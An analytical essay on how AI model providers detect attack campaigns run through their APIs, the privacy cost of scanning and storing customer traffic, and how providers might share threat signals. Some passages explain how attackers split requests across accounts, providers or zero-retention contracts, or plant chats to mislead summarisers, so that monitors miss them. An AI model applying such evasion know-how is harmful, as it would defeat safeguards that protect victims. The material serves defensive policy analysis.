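Published indicators may quickly lose their value for blocking new attacks. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a published description of it might soon be out of date. But a company can still search last year's logs for a server the attackers have since abandoned, and find out that they broke in. This is a good reason to publish indicators even when the operator will replace them all. The provider should usually publish them just after removing the accounts it knows about, unless victims need the warning sooner.

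### Is blocking worth it?

Much of this evidence makes detection look futile. Replacement accounts are cheap, simulated thieves often evade banks' fraud detectors, and an attacker who can keep retrying will eventually get past any defence that rarely blocks honest users. Some operators will also move to downloadable models, which no provider can monitor.

Fraudsters have beaten individual card checks for decades, but Britain still lost less than half as much to card fraud per pound spent in 2025 as in 2008. Zhipu's retreat from Fable shows that safeguards can make even a determined, well-funded operator settle for something it wanted less. But if the operator switches to a model that is nearly as capable, the provider it left may mistake its departure for success.

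Providers may not need to catch every attacker if they can make accounts expensive enough to replace, but this works better against operators who need many accounts. If a replacement account costs $40 (an illustrative figure, since the only seller at that price was a scammer), a model-copying operation that replaces 5,000 accounts pays $200,000, while an intruder who needs 20 pays $800. Making accounts ten times as expensive would raise those costs to $2 million and $8,000. Paying $2 million might end the model-copying operation, but $8,000 would hardly matter to GTG-50020, which sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data it stole from one victim.

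Blocking an intruder early matters much more than the price of its next account. If the provider blocks an agent while it is still looking for a way in, the victim may have time to fix the weakness or cancel a stolen password. A block that comes after the agent has copied the database is too late, because the data is worth more to the attacker than even a very expensive account.

The number of bans is a poor measure of success, because one operator who replaces 20 banned accounts adds 20 bans to the total and may do as much damage as before. A provider would learn more by recording how far each operator got before the first block and how long they took to return.

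## What monitoring costs in privacy

A provider doesn't know in advance which accounts belong to attackers, so it has to monitor all of them. Nearly all the traffic it examines comes from people who have done nothing wrong, and some of it is highly confidential.

### Scanning, storing, reading and disclosing

"Monitoring" can mean four different intrusions. Automatic scanning means software examines a request without any person seeing it. Storage means the provider keeps the text after answering the request. Human reading means an employee or contractor looks at the text. Disclosure means the provider passes the text to someone else, such as the police or another company.

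A law firm's agent might compare drafts of a secret merger agreement, a hospital's might summarise patients' records, and a security company's might test its clients' networks with a file of their passwords.

Scanning reduces the law firm's privacy only a little if the software keeps nothing, because the model has to process the text anyway to answer. Storing the text reduces it more, because an opposing party could ask a court for the stored copy. Letting a person read the text may breach the firm's duties to its client. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated businesses wanted their own staff to do any human review of flagged traffic. Strict rules often govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

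A hospital that uses Anthropic's API has to know where each piece of text it sends goes. Anthropic offers special terms for patient data, but its *API and data retention* warns customers not to put patient information in the schemas that define certain tools, because Anthropic caches those schemas separately with weaker protection.

The security company probably has the most to lose. Its work looks like an attack, so scanning will flag its traffic more often than the other customers', and the provider can then store that traffic and have people read it. The stored traffic would also be extremely useful to a thief.

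False alarms are therefore also a privacy problem. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, even for customers with special terms for patient data. In the earlier invented example, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% flagged 95 attackers and 1,000 legitimate customers. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the provider could keep text from all 1,000 of those legitimate customers long after it would otherwise have deleted it.

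### What each signal needs

| Signal | Scanning of text | Storage | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | None | Account history | Rarely |
| Tempo | None | Times and counts | Rarely |
| Text classifiers and activation probes | All requests | Scores, if evidence is to add up | To check a flag |
| Order of actions | All requests | Earlier steps, unless the customer resends them | To check a flag |
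| Summaries | All requests | Summaries of past sessions | To check a flag |
| Links between accounts based on content | All requests | Details such as server names from many accounts | Usually, before a ban |

None of these signals requires the provider to disclose text to another company, but the least intrusive ones are among the weakest. For example, the provider can notice the same password in two accounts only if it scans both and keeps something from the first until the password appears in the second.

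### What the providers keep

The table gives the main API terms as of November 2026, from OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's documentation. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after serving them.

| Terms | Ordinary text | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
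| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not kept | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Not kept | Text that classifiers flag, which staff may read |
| Anthropic, most models | Deleted within 30 days | Flagged text, up to two years |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Not kept | Flagged text, up to two years |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Flagged text, for longer |

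The entry for most Anthropic models comes from a June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* Newer technical documentation goes further, stating that the company does not keep conversations by default, except with Covered Models.

Covered Models are the ones Anthropic considers most dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from June 9, 2026, their 5.1 versions from August 31, and their 5.2 versions from November 9. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic employees cannot read stored conversations with these models by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

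Many businesses objected to the 30-day rule. Anthropic kept it as the default, but now temporarily offers eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their internal applications. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this change.

OpenAI decides more case by case. It can tell a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer available with zero data retention. It may then move the customer to Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, or it may keep encrypted logs that staff cannot read unless the law requires it. Customers approved for OpenAI's cyber models do not automatically get zero data retention.

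Buying model access through a cloud company can change who holds the records. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data and keeps stored text from Covered Models in its own systems. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds that text. An operator who runs one campaign through both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API therefore splits its records between two companies.

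### Why zero data retention hides campaigns

A provider can still examine a single run under zero data retention. With a stateless API, a request late in the run usually contains the whole conversation so far, so a monitor can read the earlier steps before the provider discards them. But when the operator starts a new run or changes accounts, the provider has no earlier text to compare with the new requests.

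Under its cyber safeguards, OpenAI can let a slightly suspicious request from an ordinary customer through and reconsider it when more evidence arrives. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual requests that its classifiers flag as suspicious.

Suppose a request has a 2% chance of being part of an attack. A provider that keeps logs can wait to see what the account does next. Without logs, it must either block the request, which will be a mistake 49 times out of 50, or answer it and lose the evidence.

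OpenAI seems to keep some information even about customers with zero data retention. They can lose access once their suspicious activity passes set thresholds, which would be hard to enforce without some kind of count. Anthropic says it keeps the results of its safety classifiers for such customers.

Keeping logs for 30 days may not be enough to investigate a campaign. The hacks of the Mexican government began in December 2025, but Gambit Security did not publish its findings until February. By then, a provider with 30-day logs would have deleted the December requests unless it had flagged them.

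### Scores, counters and keyed hashes

Wald's test adds up the evidence from each request, so a provider could delete the text and keep only a running total. An attacker who sends 570 slightly suspicious requests can reach the limit even if the provider deletes each one immediately after scoring it.

If the provider does not keep old requests, it cannot rescore them when it discovers that a classifier was wrong. It also cannot review the conversation when a customer appeals, or search past traffic for a technique that it learned about later.

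Scores can reveal secrets too. If a law firm's cyber score jumps in the same week that a company discovers a break-in, someone who sees the score might guess that the company has hired the firm. Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* allows it to keep classifier scores from flagged chats for up to seven years, compared with two years for the text. Counters, such as the number of port scans an account runs each day, usually reveal less, but they are also less useful for working out whose network the agent was scanning.

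Keyed hashes preserve more of the evidence for linking accounts. A provider could replace each password or internal server name in a tool result with a scrambled code computed from it and a secret key. The same password always produces the same code, so the provider could still tell that two accounts had used it.

But anyone who has the key can test guesses. Given a list of 10,000 company names, they could compute the code for each and learn which ones a law firm's agent had mentioned. Even without the key, a match between a law firm and a bank might expose a merger that both are working on. The method is also fragile, because adding one character to a server name changes its code completely.

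A provider could reduce these risks by hashing only passwords and server names, keeping the hashing key in protected hardware, and destroying the key every month. Nobody could then test guesses against the old hashes, but the provider also couldn't use them to recognise a returning operator.

### How Clio groups conversations

Providers can also study groups of conversations instead of individual ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this.

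1. A model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts one of these facets into an embedding and groups similar conversations together.
3. It discards groups that have too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.
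6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can explore.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It recovered the correct broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

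Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse that was not visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access.

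It also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers, which had wrongly flagged conversations about résumés, security-related programming, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Fixing such mistakes improves privacy because reviewers see fewer innocent conversations.

### Small groups and small campaigns

Discarding small groups protects people with unusual problems. If only three people ask about a rare disease, a summary of their conversations might identify them. But the same rule can hide a campaign that uses few accounts. If Clio discarded every group with fewer than 50 accounts, it would still show Moonshot's 5,380 accounts but not an intruder's 20.

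When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The published privacy results therefore do not apply to this use of Clio.

The accuracy figure may not apply to hacking campaigns either, because recognising common topics is much easier than finding a rare intrusion. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Their safety runs covered only a subset of Anthropic's direct API traffic and left out trusted organisations with zero data retention.

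A minimum group size can also fail to protect people. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack in which someone plants so many chats in a group that one real user's chat is no longer hidden among other people's. The planted chats also manipulate the models that write the summaries. On a local copy of Clio, an attacker who knew a user's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of invented target chats, and was almost never wrong when confident.

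Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and described further protections it was exploring, but commented on how feasible the attack would be. In August 2026 it published group summaries from a pilot with outside researchers, along with an outside audit in which testers failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider someone who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries. This risk is much smaller for safety runs because only a few employees see the results, though an operator might still plant text to mislead them.

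### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on models to remove private details. It adds random noise so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. In its strictest form, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and any possible result,

*probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other*

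A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. At *ε* = 1, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Google has built a system similar to Clio, called *Urania*, with this kind of guarantee (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It groups conversations with a private clustering method and then summarises each group from its common keywords. *SHIP* (2026) explains that Urania adds noise when it counts keywords and conversations, so a word from one person's chat is unlikely to affect the summary. Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). In tests, evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without the guarantee.

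Differential privacy works well for learning what customers do in general, but it is unsuitable for deciding whom to ban because it limits how much one account's data can affect the result. If a detector's decisions are differentially private for each account and it wrongly flags a share *f* of legitimate accounts, it can catch at most a share *e^ε × f* of malicious ones. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and *ε* = 1, it would catch at most 0.027% of attackers who each use one account. Catching 95% of them would require an *ε* of at least 9.2, which would allow one person's data to make a result 9,500 times as likely.

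Larger campaigns are easier to notice because the guarantee weakens for groups. For *k* accounts, the limit is *e^(kε) × f*. At *ε* = 1, this limit no longer rules out detecting a campaign of 10 or more accounts. A provider could use a private summary to learn that a large campaign probably exists, but it would need a less private method to find the accounts.

### Monitoring inside sealed hardware

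Providers can also let software read the text while preventing their own staff from doing so. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. Before sending data, a customer's software can ask for an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which program is running inside.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that runs AI tools this way on AMD and Nvidia hardware. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone gets an anonymous credential showing that it runs the real WhatsApp. The phone sends the request through another company's relay to hide its network address from Meta, and checks the attestation before starting an encrypted session.

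Meta deliberately hides which user sent which request, which protects privacy very well but would make a hacking campaign very hard to catch. A model provider would need to give each account a stable code that its monitor could recognise inside the sealed hardware. The monitor could then compare accounts and release only the codes of suspicious accounts.

Google's Private AI Compute already includes AI safety modules. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, including those modules. The review excluded the underlying platform based on AMD's hardware, so it does not cover every part that users have to trust.

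*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali at OpenAI, argues that these technologies can support strong safeguards without routine human access. It also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates. A reviewer who cannot see a conversation will struggle to tell whether a ban based on it was wrong. Customers also have to check each new version of the program if the provider can change it at will.

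### Letting customers hold the evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to monitor related requests while the customer keeps the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August, in which automated systems compare related interactions and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI began rolling out the system on September 22. When a classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or the system selects one as a sample, the system encrypts the text and stores it in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of these records.

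This is much better than discarding everything, but a campaign made up of slightly suspicious requests could still leave few records. If the classifier referred none of an attacker's 570 requests and the system sampled 1% of them (an invented rate), it would store about six.

OpenAI also doesn't specify in its announcement whether the system compares one customer's text with another's. If the system doesn't, an intruder using API keys stolen from 20 companies would leave evidence in 20 separate data stores, and no monitor would analyze it together.

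Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff can investigate. This suits a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work very badly if an attacker had opened the account, because the alert would warn the attacker. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations and by keeping its real-time classifiers running on all traffic.

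### What the law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when traffic contains information about identifiable people. A business customer usually decides how this information is used, and the provider must follow the customer's instructions. If the provider scans the traffic for its own purposes, it may become legally responsible for that use and need its own legal justification.

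Under the GDPR, a provider's most likely justification for scanning API traffic is "legitimate interests", which can include preventing fraud and protecting networks if the processing is strictly necessary. But health data needs an additional justification, and the GDPR's list of these does not include legitimate interests. This makes it harder to justify scanning traffic that contains health data, such as a hospital's.

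The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but a provider may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. It should therefore be able to explain why it chose 30 days instead of 10 or 90. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which might include banning a freelancer who depends on the service. For customers in the European Economic Area, OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) makes its Irish company the contracting party.

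The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so contracts matter more. The Stored Communications Act lets communications providers look at messages stored on their own systems but restricts them from disclosing the contents to others. The exceptions include consent, protecting the provider's rights or property, and emergencies that threaten someone's life. Congress passed the law in 1986, and how it applies to conversations with AI models is not fully settled.

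American law adds protections for some kinds of data. A hospital needs a special contract with any vendor that handles patient records for it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

A provider that stores text may lose control over when to delete it. In May 2025, a federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

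### The case against scanning everyone

Civil-liberties objections to broad scanning are partly about scale: in the earlier invented example, a provider scans a million accounts to look for 100 attackers. Police normally need some reason to suspect a person before searching their papers. In the United States, constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, but usually not to a company that chooses to scan its own traffic.

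People may also behave differently when they know software is examining their words. A lawyer may leave important facts out of a question, or a journalist may avoid the best tool for analysing a leaked document.

A provider can also start using a scanning system for more than its original purpose. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Staff read some of these conversations and removed accounts, mostly for producing ordinary campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to enforce its rules, but a government could demand a similar search for its critics. The civil-society experts Anthropic consulted about Clio discussed government access to data.

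Anthropic replies that it restricts who can see Clio's results, collects as little data as it can, and does not let Clio analyse conversations by location. It also argues that describing the system publicly is better than building it in secret. Both providers add that some serious attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, so a ban on such comparisons would protect those attackers too.

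The case for monitoring is strong for intrusions, because a missed campaign can expose far more private data than the monitoring does. GTG-50029's operator alone took personal records of party members and donors. The case is much weaker for ordinary rule-breaking, which rarely justifies keeping everyone's text or letting staff read it.

The promises about access are harder to judge, because a provider can change its own rules, as Anthropic did when it introduced 30-day retention. Encryption keys held by the customer and access logs the customer can inspect give better protection than a promise. Anthropic offers both to eligible organisations. The hospital could use the logs to check who had opened its records, but its patients would still have to trust the hospital to check.

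## Sharing signals between providers

Even a provider that monitors all its own traffic sees only part of a campaign that runs on several companies' models. The attacker who broke into the FortiGate firewalls used one provider's model for planning and another's for moving around inside victims' networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

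OpenAI saw an example in 2025, when it banned Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware. The users had also researched how DeepSeek, a Chinese model, could automate more of the work. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. Providers can also learn about shared operators from each other's public reports, but this is slow. OpenAI learned from one of Anthropic's reports that both companies had disrupted the same influence operator.

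An attacker who uses several providers divides the evidence, just as one who uses several accounts does. If three providers each receive 190 of the 570 slightly suspicious requests in the earlier illustration, they have enough evidence together to act, but none has enough alone.

### How card companies pool evidence

Visa and Mastercard carry payment requests between the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank, so they see payments on cards from thousands of banks. Visa gives each payment a risk score and sends the score to the cardholder's bank, which decides whether to approve the payment. If a thief spends an hour testing 300 stolen cards, two from each of 150 banks, with small purchases at one online shop, the network sees all 300 purchases when each bank sees only two.

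Visa said in 2019 that its scoring helped banks prevent about $25 billion of fraud a year. Mastercard said in 2024 that a new version of its score improved fraud detection by 20% on average. Both companies sell these services, and outsiders can't easily check either figure.

Issuers also pool training data. FICO, which makes the widely used Falcon fraud software, trains its models on payment records from many issuers. A small bank with 40 confirmed frauds a month can use a model trained on millions. AI model providers have far fewer confirmed cases than banks, so they might gain even more from pooling. But they would first have to agree on labels, because one provider may ban an account for security work that another has approved.

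Federated learning lets companies train a shared model without pooling their data. Each company trains the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. Swift, which carries messages between banks, tested this with 13 financial institutions in 2025. The shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. However, the test used ten million artificial transactions, and artificial fraud contains only the patterns its designers thought of.

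### Tracing stolen cards to one shop

Pooling data can also show where thieves got card details. Suppose 70 issuers find 200 cards with fraudulent charges between them, and 120 of those cards had recently been used at the same chain of petrol stations. If only 2% of all cards had been used there, we would expect about four of the 200 by chance. The chain has probably leaked its customers' details, and the issuers can replace other cards used there before anyone misuses them. Investigators call such a merchant the common point of purchase.

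An issuer with only three of the 200 cards would struggle to reach this conclusion. Even if two of the three had been used at the petrol stations, at least one of a thousand equally popular shops would probably match two or more of them by chance.

In December 2013 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a small American bank had bought about 20 of its own customers' stolen cards from a criminal website. The cardholders had all recently shopped at Target, which had just suffered a huge breach.

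Model providers could trace stolen API keys in a similar way. Anthropic found that in several of the GTG-50014 intrusions, the attackers got the target's AI keys from its software vendors. GTG-50020 exposed keys for several model providers by attacking one vendor. Each provider might notice only three or four stolen keys, but together the providers might find that the keys' owners have just one vendor in common. They could then warn that vendor's other customers.

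Tracing keys would take more work than tracing cards. A card issuer already has a list of the shops where each card was used, but a model provider usually doesn't know which vendors hold a customer's key, so it would have to ask each key's owner and pool the answers.

### Sharing schemes with rules

Banks need legal permission to discuss suspicious customers with one another. In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act protects financial institutions from liability when they voluntarily share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. To qualify, they must register with the Treasury's financial-crime office, check that the other institution has registered too, keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes.

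Singapore's central bank launched an information-sharing platform called COSMIC with six large banks in April 2024. It covers the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank can ask another for information, volunteer it, or put a customer on a watchlist, and each successive step requires stronger warning signs. AI providers could set similar thresholds, so that a mildly suspicious account might justify a question to another provider, while only a confirmed intrusion would justify an alert to all of them.

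A closer precedent is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, a group of technology companies, launched in 2023 to protect children from sexual abuse online. Members share signals such as email addresses, usernames and codes that identify known abuse images. During the pilot, the file-hosting service Mega shared links with the group, and Meta investigated them and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts as a result. The Tech Coalition tells members to treat a signal as a clue and investigate it under their own rules.

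Any Lantern member that finds a known abuse image can be sure that it is illegal, but an AI provider that detects a port scan cannot be sure that the scan is, because it may be part of a security test that the target has paid for.

### What AI providers could share

The table runs from the least revealing kind of information to the most.

| What a provider shares | Example | How others could use it | Main risk |
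|---|---|---|---|
| Technique description | Agents rebuild malware until security products miss it | Write their own detectors | Other attackers may copy it |
| Scaffold signature | A fingerprint of the instructions and tool definitions | Find runs with the same scaffold | Honest testers may use the same public framework |
| Infrastructure indicator | The address of a server that receives stolen data | Search tool calls for the address | Someone innocent may rent the server later |
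| Account identifier | An email address or phone number | Check for the same customer | It may belong to an innocent person |
| Transcript | A complete agent run | Study the whole attack | It may contain the victim's passwords and data |

Technique descriptions are easy to share widely, and they stay useful longest because an operator can change servers much faster than methods. Account identifiers go out of date quickly, and sharing them can harm the wrong person, so a provider should send them only to companies the same operator is likely to be using, and with an expiry date. A provider should rarely need to send a transcript, since a list of the victim's server names might be enough for another provider to search its own traffic.

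If a provider shares the account details behind a stolen key, other companies may block the victim. The provider should instead share information that identifies the attacker's server or scaffold.

Providers would also need to exchange indicators automatically, because a monthly meeting of threat analysts would help with the next campaign but not with one in progress. They would keep slower channels, such as meetings, for explaining the indicators.

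### What they share now

The main private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information the agreement covers: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them; and dangerous capabilities, including hacking.

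The agreement clearly covers a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. It may not cover the email address of a customer who broke into a hospital through a series of ordinary-looking requests, without such a prompt. But it lets members use what they receive to profile attackers and improve their monitoring, so they may well interpret it broadly.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum says this has improved its members' security, but it doesn't say how many campaigns or accounts they found as a result. It also plans to try sharing with companies outside the forum. At present, an operator who moves from OpenAI to DeepSeek, or to a small company hosting open-weight models, is using a provider outside the forum.

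Members seem to have cooperated most visibly against companies that copy their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the forum to detect such copying. Copying hurts the providers themselves, so this cooperation isn't strong evidence that they would work as hard to protect other victims, such as a hacked hospital.

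Providers also contact other companies directly. OpenAI says it shared indicators with industry partners after banning the Russian-speaking malware developers and the Korean-language accounts described in its 2025 report. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its 2026 cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Neither company lists the recipients or says how quickly it told them.

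The US government has several channels for sharing information, but none is designed mainly for comparing suspicious accounts. Many developers have voluntary arrangements with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily reporting AI-related threats. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, which collects reports of software flaws and helps get them fixed. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that at the end of that month the government had not explained what confidentiality protections would apply. Fixing flaws faster would make intrusions harder, but a provider still wouldn't learn that another provider had banned the intruder.

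According to Cybersecurity Dive, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed three government bodies to set up an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Progress has been slow, and the centre does not appear to have opened. In February, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that talks were continuing and that a CISA official knew of no completion date. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for its own Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

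Experts disagree about whether new institutions would help. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Hersman argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He is probably right about the forum's six members, which already have an agreement and staff who know one another. But the existing channels were not built for resellers or small hosting companies, which attackers can also use.

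### Comparing lists without revealing them

Two providers may want to know which banned customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Private set intersection is a group of cryptographic methods for doing this. One version works by raising numbers to powers and taking remainders.

Suppose Provider A has banned Pat and Quinn, and Provider B has banned Quinn and Robin. A public rule turns Pat's email address into the number 2, Quinn's into 3 and Robin's into 12. Each provider also chooses a secret number, 4 for A and 5 for B.

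1. A raises each of its numbers to the power of 4, divides by 47 and keeps the remainder. Pat's 2 becomes 16, and Quinn's 3 becomes 34. A sends 16 and 34 to B.
2. B does the same with the power of 5. Quinn's 3 becomes 8, and Robin's 12 becomes 14. B sends 8 and 14 to A.
3. Each provider applies its own secret to the numbers it has received. B turns 16 and 34 into 6 and 7. A turns 8 and 14 into 7 and 17.
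4. They exchange these results, keeping them in order. Both lists contain a 7, and each provider can see that it belongs to Quinn.

The match works because the order of the secrets doesn't matter. If *h* is the number for an email address, and *a* and *b* are the secrets, then

*(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a*

A does not learn that B banned Robin, and B does not learn that A banned Pat, though each learns the length of the other's list. Anyone could break this toy version by trying every possible secret, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

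More simply, both providers could hash their lists with the same public formula and compare the codes, but this protects phone numbers very badly. A British mobile number has nine digits after the initial 07, so there are only a billion possibilities. A computer testing a million a second could hash them all in about 17 minutes and recover every number on the list.

Private set intersection prevents this attack because a guesser also needs the other provider's secret. But it can't stop a provider from lying about its own list. If A adds a million phone numbers of ordinary customers, it will learn which of them B has banned. The providers could limit the length of each list, or have an auditor check that every entry comes from a banned account.

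Long random secrets are safer to compare because nobody can list all the possibilities. Suppose each provider finds the same access token, stolen from a hospital, in its traffic. The match would reveal almost nothing about other customers, and it would be strong evidence of a shared campaign unless one of the accounts belonged to the hospital's investigators.

The method finds only exact matches, so it misses an operator who registers a new email address with each provider. Neither provider can tell from a match whether the other had good reason to ban Quinn.

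### Competition law and an expiring statute

Competitors that exchange information may break competition law if they use it to fix prices or shut someone out of the market. Jointly refusing service to a cheap reseller, which competes with the providers, would be much riskier than sharing an attacker's server address, which has little to do with prices. Providers can reduce the risk by sharing evidence and deciding separately how to act on it.

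In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. The protection covers antitrust claims only if the sharing meets the law's conditions. The law first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it several times for short periods, with gaps in between.

The information sharing law is due to expire again on December 11, 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to include new limits on government pressure over online speech.

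The uncertainty seems to have done limited harm so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen much change in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He also said the law's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but should be updated to include things like model copying.

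It is harder to judge how much antitrust law holds AI providers back. According to Legis1's summary of the June hearing, Meserole said antitrust law had prevented even basic industry conversations about countering model copying. In his written evidence, he asked only for clear guidance on what companies may share. Two months before the hearing, Bloomberg had reported that three providers were already sharing information about model copying. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914* (2026) reports that a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier-model risks went to a House committee in July.

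### Privacy and shared mistakes

Sharing also spreads personal data to companies that the customer may never have dealt with. The 2015 act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat. In Europe, the GDPR's stricter rules for data about criminal offences may apply to a list of suspected hackers. Providers can avoid most of this problem by sharing techniques and scaffold signatures first, and by using private set intersection when they need to compare lists of people.

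A more serious danger is that one company's mistake could cut someone off from the whole industry. In card payments, for example, Mastercard keeps a list called MATCH of merchants whose banks have dropped them for reasons such as fraud or excessive disputed payments. Other banks check the list before accepting a merchant, so a listed shop may be unable to take cards at all. An entry lasts five years, and a merchant who disputes it normally has to persuade the bank that added it.

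AI providers should treat another company's ban as evidence that an account may be malicious, but not as sufficient reason to ban it. In an example with invented figures, suppose a second provider's ban list includes 60% of the attackers who use the first provider, but only 0.01% of its legitimate customers. An attacker is then 6,000 times as likely as a legitimate customer to be on the list. If the odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, being on the list raises them to 0.6 to 1, a probability of about 38%. That easily justifies a review, but banning everyone on the list would hit more legitimate customers than attackers.

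Shared lists can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If one provider bans a tester by mistake and two others copy the ban, a fourth may think three providers reached the same conclusion independently. Each entry should record which provider first found the evidence, and a successful appeal to that provider should remove the entry everywhere.

An attacker could abuse the shared list, for example by opening accounts in a competitor's name and misusing them until a provider adds the competitor. A dishonest member could also submit false entries. Vetting members would help prevent false entries, and requiring each member to find some suspicious activity in its own traffic before blocking anyone would help with both problems. That requirement would slow the response to a real attacker who is new to a provider, so the provider might temporarily restrict the most dangerous tools while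 it checks.

### Who pays when providers don't share

Providers also have commercial reasons not to share information about attacks. A report may reveal a weakness in the company's safeguards or the identity of a customer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, and it recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. This separation makes sense for early warnings, but regulators should not let companies use a private forum to avoid reporting serious attacks.

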